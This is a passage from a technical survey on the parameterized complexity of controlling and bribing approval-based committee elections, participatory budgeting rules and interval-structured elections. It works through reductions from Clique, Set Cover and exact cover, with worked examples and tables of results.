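With k > 1 seats, a destructive chair who wants to keep p out of every winning committee under AV needs k rivals to finish strictly ahead of p. If k is fixed and p is the only target, the problem can still be solved in polynomial time. The algorithm tries every group of k rivals. When adding voters, it considers only those who do not approve p and sorts them by which of the k rivals they approve. With two seats there are three useful kinds of voter: those who approve the first rival, the second, or both. The algorithm tries every combination of how many voters to add of each kind, about n³ combinations for n voters. When deleting voters, it does the same with those who approve p, sorted by which of the k rivals they do not approve. Under SAV, it also chooses the ballots with the fewest approvals first within each kind.

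The gap between constructive and destructive control therefore survives under AV and SAV for any fixed number of seats. The running time has k in the exponent, however, and Yang shows that this is unavoidable unless FPT = W[1]. The proof is a reduction from Clique. For a graph and a clique size κ, it constructs the following election:

- The candidates are the vertices, the target p and a companion p′.
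- κ − 2 registered voters each approve p and p′.
- For each edge, the pool contains a voter who approves its two endpoints.
- There are κ seats, and the chair may add κ(κ − 1)/2 voters.

No voter in the pool approves p, so p finishes with κ − 2 approvals. To exclude p, the chair needs κ vertices with at least κ − 1 approvals each, or at least κ(κ − 1) in total. Each added voter gives two approvals, so the budget allows exactly κ(κ − 1) approvals, and all of them must go to these κ vertices. The added voters' edges therefore all join pairs of these vertices, which form a clique. Conversely, if the graph has a clique of size κ, adding the voters for its edges excludes p.

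In the triangular prism with κ = 3, one registered voter approves p and p′, and there are three seats. Adding the three voters for the edges of the top triangle gives each of its corners two approvals. Since p has only one, the corners take all three seats. If the three edges do not form a triangle, at most two corners get more than one approval, so p is at least tied for a seat.

The companion p′ makes every ballot the same length, so SAV and NSAV elect the same committees as AV. The problem is therefore hard for all three rules, even when the number of seats, the budget and the number of registered voters are all small and only the pool of unregistered voters and the list of candidates are large.

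For deletions, Yang gives a similar proof in which each edge's voter approves p and all the vertices except the edge's endpoints. Deleting that voter brings the two endpoints one approval closer to p. Initially, p leads every vertex by κ − 2, so κ vertices must each gain κ − 1 to overtake p, which again requires a clique.

### When almost everyone wins a seat

Large committees create a different difficulty. If there are as many seats as rivals, only one candidate loses. A destructive chair must then put every rival ahead of p, and so has the same covering problem as a constructive chair.

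Yang uses this to reduce Set Cover to adding voters. There are no registered voters, each element is a candidate, and for each set the pool contains a voter who approves its elements. Nobody approves p, so p is in no winning committee exactly when every element gets at least one approval. The problem is therefore W[2]-hard when parameterized by the budget. The proof works for AV, SAV, NSAV and PAV, because all four rules fill the seats with approved candidates if there are enough of them.

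For deletions, each set has a voter who approves its elements and p, and h other voters approve all the elements, where h is the number of sets allowed in the cover. The chair may delete all but h of the set voters. With the sets {1,2}, {2,3} and {3,4} and h = 2, the ballots are 12p, 23p, 34p and two copies of 1234. There are four seats, and the chair may delete one voter. Deleting the voter with 23p leaves p with two approvals and the others with three each, so p loses. Deleting the voter with 34p leaves candidate 4 tied with p, so p can still win a seat. Only 2h voters remain, so the problem is W[2]-hard when parameterized by the number of voters left.

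Even with one seat, keeping candidates out can be as hard as making one win if the chair wants to keep out many of them, because keeping out everyone except q is the same as making q win.

### Two seats are enough under CCAV and PAV

Under CCAV and PAV, the gap disappears once the committee has two seats, even with only one target candidate p. The winning committee must beat every committee that contains p, and there may be many of these because p can be combined with many other candidates.

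A reduction from Set Cover shows this for both rules. The candidates are a, b, p and the Set Cover elements. There are 4q registered voters, for some q larger than the budget. A quarter of them approve a and p, a quarter b and p, a quarter a and all the elements, and a quarter b and all the elements. Every voter approves exactly one of a and b, and exactly one of p and any given element x, so {a, b} and every pair {p, x} score 4q. All other pairs score at most 3.5q.

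For each set, the pool contains a voter who approves a and every element outside the set. Adding this voter raises the score of {a, b} by one. It also raises the score of {p, x} by one, unless x is in the set. So {a, b} ends up ahead of every pair {p, x} exactly when the added voters' sets cover all the elements. The other pairs start too far behind to affect the outcome.

With the usual three sets, a budget of two and q = 3, all these pairs start with 12 points. Adding the voters for {1,2} and {3,4} raises {a, b} to 14 points and each {p, x} to 13. If the chair instead adds the voters for {1,2} and {2,3}, the pair {p, 4} also reaches 14 and ties with {a, b}.

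A similar election works for deleting voters. It also has one voter for each triple in an exact-cover problem, who approves the triple's three elements, and three voters who approve only a. All the relevant pairs then start with a score of 4q + 3, and the chair has to delete voters whose triples together cover every element. Yang's zero-budget theorem does not apply to these cases, because comparing all the pairs is enough to find the winners when there are two seats.

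### Overlap under the greedy rules

Under GreedyCC and sequential PAV, destructive control by adding voters is W[1]-hard when parameterized by the committee size. Yang's proof uses a graph in which every vertex has D edges. The candidates are p and the vertices, and there are κ seats. D registered voters approve only p, and ties go against p. The chair may add up to κD voters from a pool that contains one voter for each edge, who approves the edge's two endpoints. To keep p out, each round needs a vertex that adds at least as much to the score as p would. A vertex can do this only if all D of its edge voters have been added and none of them approves a candidate already elected, so the κ winners must form an independent set.

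In a cycle of four vertices with κ = 2, the chair adds all four edge voters and the greedy rules elect two opposite vertices. In the complete graph on four vertices, any two vertices share an edge, so after the first wins a seat, a second adds at most 2 points under GreedyCC and 2.5 under sequential PAV. Candidate p adds 3 and wins the second seat.

Under AV, with the same ballots and tie-breaking, a voter who approves two winners gives each a full point. The chair can therefore add fewer voters by choosing vertices that share edges. If the budget is reduced to κD − κ(κ − 1)/2, the chair succeeds exactly when the graph has a clique of size κ.

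The table summarises Yang's parameterised results for the destructive goal. They hold with a single target except where noted.

| Rule | Adding voters | Deleting voters |
|---|---|---|
| AV, SAV, NSAV | W[2]-hard for ℓ; W[1]-hard for k, ℓ and registered voters together | W[2]-hard for the voters left; W[1]-hard for k and ℓ together |
| CCAV, PAV | W[1]-hard for k, even if ℓ = 0 | W[1]-hard for k, even if ℓ = 0 |
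| GreedyCC | W[1]-hard for k | W[2]-hard for ℓ (many targets) |
| Sequential PAV | W[1]-hard for k; W[1]-hard for ℓ | W[2]-hard for ℓ (many targets) |

### Few candidates or few voters

If there are few candidates, voter control is FPT under AV, SAV, CCAV and PAV. Yang proves this for a constructive chair who may both add and delete voters, with a separate budget for each. For AV and SAV, the algorithm has three steps:

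1. Guess which favourite f will have the lowest final score among the favourites.
2. Guess a group L of at least m − k other candidates, none of them favourites, who will all finish strictly below f.
3. Solve an integer program that checks whether the chair can bring this about.

If the guesses are correct, at most k candidates are outside L, so all the favourites win seats. There are at most m × 2^m combinations of guesses. For each ballot type S, the program has two unknowns: x(S), the number of registered voters with that ballot the chair deletes, and y(S), the number the chair adds from the pool. Neither can exceed the number of such voters available, and the totals must stay within the two budgets. Every candidate's final score is a linear function of these unknowns, so the conditions on f and L are linear inequalities.

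In the opening example, c is the only favourite, so f = c, and the algorithm can guess L = {b, p}. The condition that c finishes ahead of b simplifies to y(c) + y(ac) + x(ab) − x(ac) ≥ 2. A chair who may add one voter and delete one can meet it by setting y(c) = 1 and x(ab) = 1. Candidate a then has six approvals, c has five and b has four.

With m candidates, the program has at most 2 × 2^m unknowns, compared with up to 4^m for bribery, because the chair cannot turn one ballot into another. For ten candidates, that is 2,048 instead of about a million. For CCAV and PAV, one can guess a committee W, as for bribery, and require it to score strictly more than every committee that lacks a favourite candidate or, if the chair is destructive, every committee that contains a target.

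If there are few voters, including those in the pool, the chair can try every group of voters to add or delete, under CCAV and PAV as well as AV and SAV. The Clique reduction has only κ − 2 registered voters, but its pool has one voter for every edge of the graph.

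## Adding or deleting candidates

A chair who cannot change the ballots or the electorate may still be able to decide which candidates stand. In control by adding candidates, the chair may admit up to ℓ candidates from a pool, knowing which voters approve each of them. In control by deleting candidates, the chair may remove up to ℓ candidates, but must leave at least k and may not remove a favourite or a target.

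Under approval voting with one seat, adding candidates can never make p the sole winner and deleting rivals can never make p lose, because a candidate's approvals do not depend on who else stands. The chair can find the opposite attacks just by counting approvals. The chair makes p win by deleting every rival with at least as many approvals as p, and makes p lose by adding one candidate with more.

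The same is true of AV committees. A candidate p belongs to every winning committee only if fewer than k rivals have at least as many approvals as p, and adding candidates can only increase the number of such rivals. Deleting rivals can only reduce the number with more approvals than p, so it cannot cause p to be excluded from all winning committees.

In the nine-voter election with two seats, a, b, c and p have seven, five, four and one approvals. The chair can guarantee c a seat by deleting a or b, and can keep b out by adding a newcomer with six or more approvals. To seat several favourites, the chair deletes other candidates who have at least as many approvals as the weakest favourite, until the rest of them fit on the committee alongside the favourites. To keep out several targets, the chair adds candidates who have more approvals than the strongest target, until k candidates do.

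Yang derives AV's immunity to destructive deletion from a general condition called the Chernoff property. A rule has this property if, whenever some candidates are deleted, the remaining members of any original winning committee all belong to a single winning committee of the new election. Every rule with this property is immune to destructive deletion. SAV, CCAV, PAV and the greedy rules all lack it.

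### Newcomers who split points or take over voters

Under SAV, an added candidate can weaken a rival by taking some of its supporters' points. Suppose there is one seat, three voters approve r and two approve p, so r wins by three points to two. If x joins and r's three supporters also approve x, then r and x have 1.5 points each and p wins with two. If all three candidates are already running, the chair can make p lose by deleting x.

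Under CCAV and PAV, an added candidate can represent voters who previously needed two committee members. Yang gives an example with two seats and eight voters, of whom two approve only a, three approve b and d, and three approve c and d. Without d, both rules elect b and c. If d stands, a and d satisfy all eight voters and score 8 under both rules, while the next best committee scores 6 under CCAV and 7.5 under PAV. The greedy rules also elect a and d, since d wins the first seat and a then adds more to the score than b or c. Candidate a therefore wins if d is added and loses if d is deleted.

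A committee's score under CCAV and PAV depends only on its own members, so an added candidate can help another candidate win only by winning a seat too. If the chair has k favourites, enough to fill every seat, adding candidates cannot help them, because any committee that already scores as much as the favourites is still available. Yang shows that both rules are immune to adding candidates in this case.

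This also makes adding candidates easy when the number of seats is fixed. The chair can try every committee W that contains the favourites, add only those members of W who are in the pool, and check that every committee lacking a favourite scores less than W. Adding anyone else would only create more competing committees.

### Deleting candidates when there are two seats

With one seat, CCAV and PAV are the same as AV, so the chair can easily find whom to delete. Yang proves that the constructive problem is NP-hard with two seats, even with one favourite and at most two approvals per ballot. The proof starts from Clique on a graph in which every vertex has D edges. For a clique size κ, the election is as follows:

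- The candidates are the vertices and p, and there are two seats.
- D voters approve only p.
- For each edge, one voter approves its two endpoints.
- The chair may delete all but κ of the vertices.

Every candidate has D approvals, and deleting others does not change this, so a committee of two scores at most 2D. It scores exactly 2D when no voter approves both members, which is the case for p with any vertex and for two vertices without an edge between them. Two vertices joined by an edge score only 2D − 1 under CCAV and 2D − ½ under PAV, because one voter approves both.

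So p belongs to every winning committee exactly when every two remaining vertices share an edge. At least κ vertices remain, so if the chair succeeds, the graph has a clique of size κ. Conversely, if the graph has such a clique, the chair can succeed by deleting all the other vertices.

In the triangular prism with κ = 3, the chair may delete three corners. If the top triangle remains, any two of its corners score 5 under CCAV, while p and a corner score 6, so p is certain to win a seat. If two top corners and one bottom corner remain, at least two of them share no edge. That pair also scores 6, so p might not win a seat.

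The number of vertices left is κ, so the problem is W[1]-hard when parameterized by the number of candidates who remain. For a fixed number of seats, it is FPT in ℓ, the number of deletions allowed. The algorithm tries every committee W that contains p. For each W, it must keep all of W's members and delete at least one member of every committee that lacks p and scores at least as much as W. It picks one such committee, tries deleting each of its k members in turn, and repeats this until no such committee remains or the budget runs out. This gives at most k^ℓ possibilities for each W.

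The destructive problem is still easy with two seats and one target, p. The algorithm tries every pair W without p. Each committee containing p has only one other member, whom the chair must delete if that committee scores at least as much as W. By contrast, destructive control by adding or deleting voters is already hard with two seats, as discussed in the last section.

### Shared points under SAV

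Under SAV, both constructive problems are NP-hard with a single seat. For adding candidates, Yang reduces from exact cover by triples. In the three-by-three grid, the nine elements are registered candidates, and the nine triples (rows, columns and wrapped diagonals) are in the pool. For each element, one voter approves only that element, and another approves it and the three triples that contain it. Before any triples are added, each element has two points. Three more voters approve p, one alone, one with one dummy candidate and one with two, so p has 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 11/6 points.

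The chair may add three candidates. Adding a triple lowers each of its elements to 1.5 points. Since p wins only if every element's score falls, the three added triples must cover the whole grid.

The difficulty with deletions is that removing a candidate can help p's rivals as well as p. In Yang's proof, the triples are already candidates. For each triple, six voters approve p and that triple. For each element, 36 voters approve it and the three triples containing it. Other ballots bring p to 33 points and each element to 37. Deleting a triple gives three points to p and to each of the triple's elements. If the chair deletes the three rows, p beats the elements by 42 to 40. But an element that loses two of its triples gains nine points and ends with 46, so the deleted triples must not overlap.

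The destructive problems are also NP-hard. For adding candidates, Yang uses an election with as many seats as elements, but the idea works with one seat and one target. For each element of the grid, one voter approves p and the three triples containing that element. Before any triples join, p has nine points, and the only strong rival, r, has 4⅔. If the chair adds the three rows, each ballot approving p has two names, and p falls to 4.5 points. If the chair instead adds three triples that leave an element uncovered, p keeps at least 4.83 points and wins. The same problem is easy when the chair controls voters. Controlling candidates is harder because a new candidate affects many ballots at once, and its effect on each depends on who else has joined.

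### Results for all the rules

Under the greedy rules, the chair has to choose newcomers who together use up the support of p's rivals. Yang reduces Set Cover to constructive control by adding candidates. Each element is a registered candidate, and each set is a candidate in the pool. For each element, one voter approves it and the sets that contain it. One additional voter approves only p. Ties favour sets over elements and elements over p. To test whether h sets can cover every element, the election has h + 1 seats and the chair may add h candidates.

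With the sets {1,2}, {2,3} and {3,4} and h = 2, the chair should add {1,2} and {3,4}. They win the first two seats and satisfy all four element voters, so p wins the third. If the chair instead adds {1,2} and {2,3}, the voter for element 4 remains unsatisfied, so element 4 ties with p and takes the last seat.

The table summarises Yang's results, which all hold with a single favourite or target. Where a cell mentions ℓ = 0, the chair's only difficulty is again working out the current result.

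| Rule | Constructive, adding | Constructive, deleting | Destructive, adding | Destructive, deleting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV | Immune | Polynomial | Polynomial | Immune |
| SAV, NSAV | NP-hard for k = 1 | NP-hard for k = 1 | NP-hard | W[2]-hard for ℓ |
| CCAV, PAV | coNP-hard, even if ℓ = 0 | NP-hard for k = 2 | W[1]-hard for k, even if ℓ = 0 | W[1]-hard for k, even if ℓ = 0 |
| GreedyCC, sequential PAV | W[2]-hard for k and ℓ together | NP-hard | W[1]-hard for k and ℓ together | W[1]-hard for the candidates left |

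If there are few candidates, the chair can try every set of candidates to add or delete. Having few voters also helps, because under SAV, CCAV and PAV the result depends only on how many candidates of each type stand, where a candidate's type is the set of voters who approve them. With m candidates and n voters, there are at most (m + 1)^(2^n) combinations to try, so the problems are in XP for the number of voters and cannot be NP-hard for a constant number of voters unless P = NP. For some single-winner rules with ranked ballots, control is NP-hard even with a constant number of voters, and Yang asked whether this also happens with approval committees.

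Yang proves that the constructive control problems are FPT in the number of voters and the number of changes combined, but leaves open whether the number of voters alone is enough. It is enough for CCAV with one favourite p. If the chair can delete candidates until only k remain, p gets a seat. Otherwise, more than k candidates remain, and the result depends only on which types occur and whether another candidate shares p's type. Deleting only part of a type achieves nothing, so an algorithm can try every set of types to delete, always keeping p itself. When adding candidates, the chair never needs more than one of each type. In both cases, there are at most 2^(2^n) sets of types to try, and computing the result for each is FPT in the number of voters.

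### Projects with costs

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how a city should spend part of its money. The candidates are projects, each with a cost. The most widely used rule, GreedyAV, goes through the projects from most to least approved and funds each one that fits within the remaining budget. GreedyCost does the same but orders the projects by approvals per unit of cost.

AV loses its immunity when projects differ in cost, as an example in *Participatory Budgeting Project Strength via Candidate Control* (Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues, 2026) shows. A city has two units of money. Project c₁ costs one unit and has three approvals, c₂ costs two and has two approvals, and p costs one and has one approval. GreedyAV funds c₁, skips c₂ because only one unit is left, and then funds p. Without c₁, it funds c₂ first, which leaves nothing for p. Deleting a rival can therefore make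 p lose, and adding one can make p win.

The complexity depends on the rule and the size of the costs, but it is the same for adding and deleting projects, and for making a project win or lose. Under GreedyAV and GreedyCost, the problems can be solved in polynomial time if the costs are whole numbers of moderate size, but are NP-complete if the costs can be extremely large. Under Phragmén's rule and Equal Shares, which are more proportional, the problems are NP-complete even if every project costs the same. Phragmén's rule pays every voter a steady income and funds a project as soon as its supporters can afford it together. Equal Shares divides the money equally among the voters at the start and funds projects that their supporters can pay for, beginning with those that need the smallest contribution from each supporter relative to their cost.

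For moderate costs, Faliszewski and colleagues solve GreedyAV by dynamic programming. Projects that come after p in the order don't matter. The algorithm goes through the earlier ones and records the fewest deletions that leave each possible amount of money. It can either delete a project, which adds one to the count, or keep it, in which case the rule funds it if it is affordable. When the algorithm reaches p, it picks the fewest deletions that leave enough money to fund p. If each deletion has a weight, such as the project's cost, the same method finds the set with the lowest total weight.

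For very large costs, the problem is NP-complete even with two voters. Projects with the same supporters can have different costs, so the argument about types no longer works. The proof again uses exact cover by triples, with one project per triple. In the grid, each project's cost is a nine-digit number in base 4, with a 1 for each element in its triple. The top row costs 111000000, and p costs 111111111. The budget is 333333333, exactly enough for all nine triple projects, which come first in the order. Several guard projects, each costing one more than p, come next, and p comes last. The chair may delete three projects, too few to remove all the guards.

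Deleting the three rows frees exactly enough money for p but not enough for any guard. If the three deleted triples overlap, deleting them frees either too little money for p or enough for a guard, which is bought before p and uses the money p needs.

### Few deletions and few different costs

*Algorithms for Candidate Control in Greedy Participatory Budgeting Rules* (Schierreich and Sornat, 2026) studies GreedyAV and GreedyCost in more detail. Trying every set of r projects to delete gives an XP algorithm parameterized by r. The paper also proves that the problem is W[1]-hard in r, even with two voters for the destructive goal and three for the constructive one.

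The problem is easier when there are few different costs, which is common because many proposers ask for the maximum amount allowed in their category. It is FPT in c and r together, where c is the number of different costs. This is because the remaining money never grows, so once a project is unaffordable, every later project that costs as much or more is unaffordable too. The algorithm splits the run into stages at the points where a new, lower cost becomes unaffordable, so there are at most about c stages. In each stage, it only has to choose how many projects of each cost to delete.

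The problem is also FPT in c and the number of voters together, provided that tied projects with the same cost are consecutive in the order. Projects with the same cost and the same number of approvals then form a block. If the money runs out within a block, deleting a project from it is pointless, because the next identical project replaces it. The algorithm guesses which blocks these are and uses an integer program to find how many projects to delete from the others. Schierreich and Sornat leave open whether the problem is FPT in c alone.

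For m projects and any ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest set of deletions within a factor of m^(1 − ε), unless P = NP. The proof for the constructive goal uses so many guards that, without an exact cover, the chair must delete a huge number of projects. By contrast, voter control under single-winner approval voting can be approximated within a logarithmic factor.

Schierreich and Sornat therefore recommend exact algorithms. They cite the experiments of Faliszewski and colleagues on real elections, in which the number of projects to delete rarely exceeds ten for most losing projects. But a large city has too many sets of ten projects to check each one, so the search has to use the structure of the costs.

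### What rivals reveal about a losing project

Faliszewski and colleagues want to use these algorithms to explain results to people whose projects lost. Earlier measures, based on bribery, show how many more votes or how much lower a cost a project would have needed to win. Deletion instead measures how much the loss depended on which other projects were competing.

An example that Schierreich and Sornat use to explain the rules shows the difference. A city has 63 units of money, and five voters decide on six projects:

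| Project | Cost | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 4 |
| B | 20 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 2 |
| E | 3 | 2 |
| F | 2 | 1 |

GreedyCost considers the projects in the order E, F, D, C, B, A. It funds the first five for 40 units, which leaves too little for A. Four of the five voters approve A. Even if the fifth did too, A would have only 0.1 approvals per unit of cost and would still come last, behind B with 0.15, so extra votes cannot get it funded. If B and C are deleted, the other three projects cost only ten units and A is affordable. A's proposer therefore learns that A lost because of B and C.

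Under GreedyAV, the same city funds A, C and E and has no money left. F would need two more approvals to overtake E, or one if ties were broken in its favour. But if E had not been on the ballot, F would have been funded with its single approval.

Faliszewski and colleagues give several reasons for counting how many rivals must be deleted for a losing project to win. A proposer chooses a project's cost and runs its campaign, but does not control which rivals are on the ballot. Some rivals may have barely met the deadline or nearly failed a formal check, so a project that needs only one deletion came close to winning. The number of deletions also shows how many projects were decisively stronger. Faliszewski and colleagues also suggest looking for the set of deleted projects with the lowest total cost, since proposers of expensive projects are probably more careful.

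Another measure is the probability that p wins if a random set of projects of a given size drops out. If this probability is much higher when the set includes project q, q is a strong rival of p. Calculating the probability exactly means counting the sets whose removal makes p win, which can be harder than finding one. Faliszewski and colleagues note that their NP-hardness proofs also show that counting is #P-hard, the equivalent of NP-hardness for counting problems.

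## Elections in which voters or candidates lie on a line

The hardness proofs so far rely on voters being able to approve any combination of candidates. Real ballots are often more orderly. If candidates differ mainly in how far left or right they stand, a voter who approves a socialist and a liberal will probably also approve a social democrat between them.

Elkind and Lackner (2015) define two such patterns in *Structure in Dichotomous Preferences*. An election has the candidate interval property (CI) if one can order the candidates so that every voter approves a consecutive block of them. It has the voter interval property (VI) if one can order the voters so that every candidate's supporters are consecutive. CI suits candidates who differ in ideology or location, while VI suits candidates who appeal to particular groups of voters. Lassota notes that voters could be ordered by age, income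 or education.

The ballots abc, a, b and c have the CI property but not the VI property, because the first voter would need to be next to all three others. The ballots ab, ac and ad have the VI property but not the CI property, because a would need to be next to b, c and d. The nine-voter election has neither property, since voters 4, 2 and 6 approve ab, bc and ac. In any order of the candidates, one of a, b and c is between the other two, and one of these voters approves those two but not the one between them. In any order of the voters, one of these three is between the other two, who share a candidate that the middle voter does not approve.

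Elkind and Lackner show that an election has the CI property if and only if its voters and candidates can be placed on a line so that each voter approves exactly the candidates within a certain distance, which may differ from voter to voter. If the distance is the same for all voters, the election has both properties. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) explains that either property can be recognised in polynomial time.

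### Why a line usually helps the attacker

With one seat, constructive control of approval voting by adding or deleting voters is NP-hard in general. *The Shield that Never Was* (2009) shows that it can be solved in polynomial time in candidate interval (CI) elections. The hardness proof, a reduction from Set Cover, relies on voters who approve the chair's preferred candidate p but not a scattered set of rivals. In a CI election, a voter who approves p but not some rival also disapproves everyone beyond that rival on the line, so the chair does not face a general covering problem.

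In single-winner elections, bribery by buying whole approval ballots is NP-complete in general but solvable in polynomial time in CI elections. *The Complexity of Manipulative Attacks in Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2011) shows that the problem stays polynomial if a few voters do not fit the order, as long as their number grows only logarithmically with the input. For ranked ballots, *Bypassing Combinatorial Protections* reports that some bribery problems also become polynomial when voters prefer candidates closer to their favourite on a common line.

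Some problems remain hard on a line. *Campaign Management under Approval-Driven Voting Rules* (2015) studies voters who both rank the candidates and approve some of their top choices. A campaigner pays voters to approve more or fewer candidates, and deciding whom to pay remains NP-hard even if the rankings follow a line. *Reinstating Combinatorial Protections for Manipulation and Bribery* (2015) examines how manipulation and bribery can become hard again on a line when voters rank only their top candidates.

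### When the bribed election must keep its order

Kusek and colleagues study bribery under approval voting (AV) in candidate interval (CI) and voter interval (VI) elections. They require the election to keep its CI or VI property after the bribery, so the restriction limits both the original ballots and the changes the briber can make.

Their example for CI is a hotel that hires extra staff for its k busiest days. The days are the candidates, and each booking is a ballot that approves consecutive days. Guests may extend, shorten or shift their stays, but each stay must still cover consecutive days. The manager wants to know how easily a given day could become one of the busiest. Their example for VI is a team of archaeologists who book each excavation site for consecutive days. Here the days are the voters and the sites are the candidates.

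The table compares the complexity of getting p onto at least one winning committee with and without an order.

| Permitted change | Prices | Any ballots | CI | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | Unit or individual | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Deleting | Unit | Polynomial | Open | Polynomial |
| Deleting | Individual | Polynomial | NP-complete | Polynomial |
| Moving to p | Unit | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
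| Moving to p | Individual | NP-complete | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Moving to anyone | Unit | Polynomial | NP-complete | Open |
| Moving to anyone | Individual | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Adding approvals stays easy. In a VI election, p's supporters must remain a block, so the briber can try every block that contains the present one. In a CI election, a voter can approve p only by also approving every candidate between p and the voter's block. Those candidates gain approvals too, but never more than p does. An algorithm fixes how many ballots to extend towards p from each side, which determines p's final score. Moving along each side towards p, it then records the lowest cost for each number of ballots extended and each number of rivals who finish ahead.

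The problem of moving approvals to p, when each move has its own price, becomes easier to solve. In the hotel example, if p is Thursday, a guest booked from Monday to Wednesday can switch a day to Thursday only by giving up Monday, because the days must stay consecutive. Each voter therefore has at most one permitted move to p, as in shift bribery under Bloc voting, and the same dynamic programming solves the problem.

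For a VI election, the algorithm tries every possible new block of supporters for p. A rival who still threatens p must have a longer block than p's new one, so at most one end of the rival's block can lie inside p's. The rival can lose approvals only from that end, so the algorithm can process the voters in order.

### How deletion becomes hard

When candidates are not ordered on a line, the briber can work out the cost of lowering each rival's score separately, then lower the cheapest ones. In a CI election, deleting a candidate from the middle of a ballot also means deleting everyone on one side of that candidate, so the cost of lowering one rival depends on which others are lowered. A reduction from exact cover by triples shows that deleting approvals at given prices is then NP-hard, even with one seat.

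As before, there are 3κ elements and 3κ triples, and each element is in three triples. For each triple, three neighbouring candidates stand for its three elements, and a "wall" candidate separates each triple from the next. Candidate p comes last in the order and has one approval, so every other candidate must fall to one approval or fewer. The voters are as follows:

- For each element, one voter approves everyone except p. This voter charges one unit for each of the three candidates who stand for the element and nothing for the others.
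- Another 2κ "filler" voters approve everyone except p. They charge nothing for deleting a wall and one unit for any other candidate.
- Each wall has a voter who approves only that wall and will not change.
- One voter approves only p.

Each wall keeps its own voter, so all the element and filler voters must stop approving it. Each of their ballots must then shrink to a block inside a single triple.

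Deleting all the priced approvals would cost 18κ² + 9κ, but the budget is 18κ², so approvals worth at least 9κ must remain. An element voter confined to one triple can keep at most one priced approval, and a filler voter can keep at most three, so together they can keep at most 3κ + 3 × 2κ = 9κ. Every filler voter must therefore keep a whole triple, and every element voter must keep approving their element's candidate in one of the remaining κ triples. Since each candidate can keep only one approval, those κ triples cover every element exactly once.

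The three-by-three grid has nine element voters and six fillers, and the budget is 162. The fillers can keep the three columns and the three diagonals, which leaves the rows for the element voters. If the ballots did not have to be blocks, the budget would always be enough, even without an exact cover, because the briber could keep any one priced approval for each candidate, and a filler could keep approvals scattered over many triples.

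Reversing the roles of voters and candidates gives a similar proof that priced moves are hard in voter-interval (VI) elections, again with one seat. When the election does not have to follow an order, a flow computation solves the one-seat case.

Unit-price moves become hard in CI elections for a related reason. Without an order, the briber can move any approval from a rival to p, unless the ballot already approves p. In a CI election, a long ballot can only slide along the line, so an approval removed at one end goes to the next candidate at the other end. That candidate may then need to lose an approval from another ballot, which must slide too, and working out which ballots to slide is NP-hard.

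### Keeping a candidate out

Kusek and colleagues describe their destructive results as preliminary, and there seems to be no complete classification for ordered elections. In VI elections, adding or deleting approvals is computationally easy at any prices. To delete approvals from the target, the attacker finds the cheapest way to shorten the target's block to the required length. To add approvals, the attacker calculates the price of extending each rival's block separately and pays for the k cheapest extensions.

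In CI elections, removing the target from the middle of a ballot can also take approvals from the rivals who need to beat it. Suppose the order is a, d, b, three voters approve all three candidates and a fourth approves only d. There are two seats, and the attacker wants to exclude d, who has four approvals to three each for a and b. If ballots did not have to be intervals of the order, deleting d from two of the long ballots would be enough. Because they do, the attacker has to empty the fourth ballot, cut one long ballot down to a and cut another down to b. These five deletions leave a and b with two approvals each and d with one.

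When the number of seats k is fixed, an algorithm can solve the problem with priced deletions in polynomial time by trying every group of k rivals and using a flow computation to decide which ballots to cut and on which side. The exponent of its running time grows with k.

### Counting PAV votes on a line

Polynomial-time algorithms for finding CCAV winners have long been known for both kinds of election. According to *Computing Thiele Rules on Interval Elections and their Generalizations*, Elkind and Lackner conjectured in 2015 that finding PAV winners was NP-hard in both. Dominik Peters disproved this for CI elections in 2018, using the integer program for PAV. For each voter, the program adds up the variables of the candidates the voter approves. In a CI election these variables are consecutive, as are those in the constraint that fixes the number of seats. Because of this structure, linear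 programming finds a whole-number solution in polynomial time.

In a VI election, the constraint on the number of seats breaks this structure. For example, with the ballots ab, ac and ad and two seats, the linear program has a solution that gives each candidate half a seat, and this solution is not a mixture of whole committees.

Two papers solved the problem for VI elections in 2026. Manurangsi and Sornat (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Thiele Voting Rules with Voter Interval Preferences*, replace the constraint on the number of seats with a penalty for each seat filled. The resulting program has whole-number solutions, and the algorithm searches for a penalty at which the program fills k seats. In the example, the best PAV scores for one, two, three and four seats are 3, 3.5, 4 and 4.5. The program elects only a if the penalty is more than half a point and everyone if it is less,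 and no penalty makes committees of two the only best choice.

To deal with this, Manurangsi and Sornat prove that any two committees of different sizes can be combined into one of any size in between, scoring at least as high as a straight line between their scores. In the example, combining {a} with all four candidates yields a committee of two that scores at least 3.5. The proof pools the blocks of supporters from both committees and re-pairs their ends so that one order sorts the blocks by both ends. It then assigns the blocks alternately to two groups, so every voter has almost the same number of approved members in each. An even split gives the highest total score because each additional approved member adds no more to a voter's score than the one before. Google's Gemini Deep Think model proved a slightly simpler version of this theorem in a single response.

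*Computing Thiele Rules on Interval Elections and their Generalizations* keeps the original linear program. If a candidate with a fractional seat has some of another candidate's supporters and no others, the algorithm shifts as much of that seat as it can to the more popular candidate. The candidates who still have fractional seats then form a CI election, which Peters's method solves. For PAV, these shifts are unnecessary because every optimal corner solution of the linear program consists of whole numbers. The algorithm also works if every voter and candidate is an interval on a line and voters approve the candidates whose intervals overlap theirs. If a tree replaces the line, even CCAV is NP-hard again.

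### What this changes for an attacker on PAV

Under PAV, even an attacker with a budget of zero faces a problem that is hard in general but not in CI or VI elections. Both 2026 algorithms allow each voter to have their own sequence of weights, so one can give p a seat first and then fill the other k − 1 seats. For voters who approve p, the next approved member is worth 1/2, the one after that 1/3, and so on. Candidate p belongs to a winning committee exactly when the resulting total equals the best score of any committee. A destructive attacker can check each target in the same way.

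Kusek and colleagues mention Chamberlin–Courant as future work, and no later paper seems to have studied bribery of CCAV or PAV in CI or VI elections. The new algorithms directly solve the case in which a briber adds approvals only for p in a VI election. With n voters, p has at most n(n + 1)/2 possible blocks of supporters, and checking the result for each takes polynomial time under PAV, CCAV and every other rule in the same family, whatever the prices. The same method finds the cheapest way to exclude a single candidate by deleting only that candidate's approvals.

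This does not work for CI elections. There the briber has to choose among up to 2^n combinations of ballots to extend to p, and each extension also adds approvals for the candidates in between. These extra approvals do no harm under AV. Under PAV, however, one extension can give a voter several new members of a rival committee, which can raise that committee's score by more than the score of any committee containing p.

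## Measuring how close a result was: robustness and participatory budgeting

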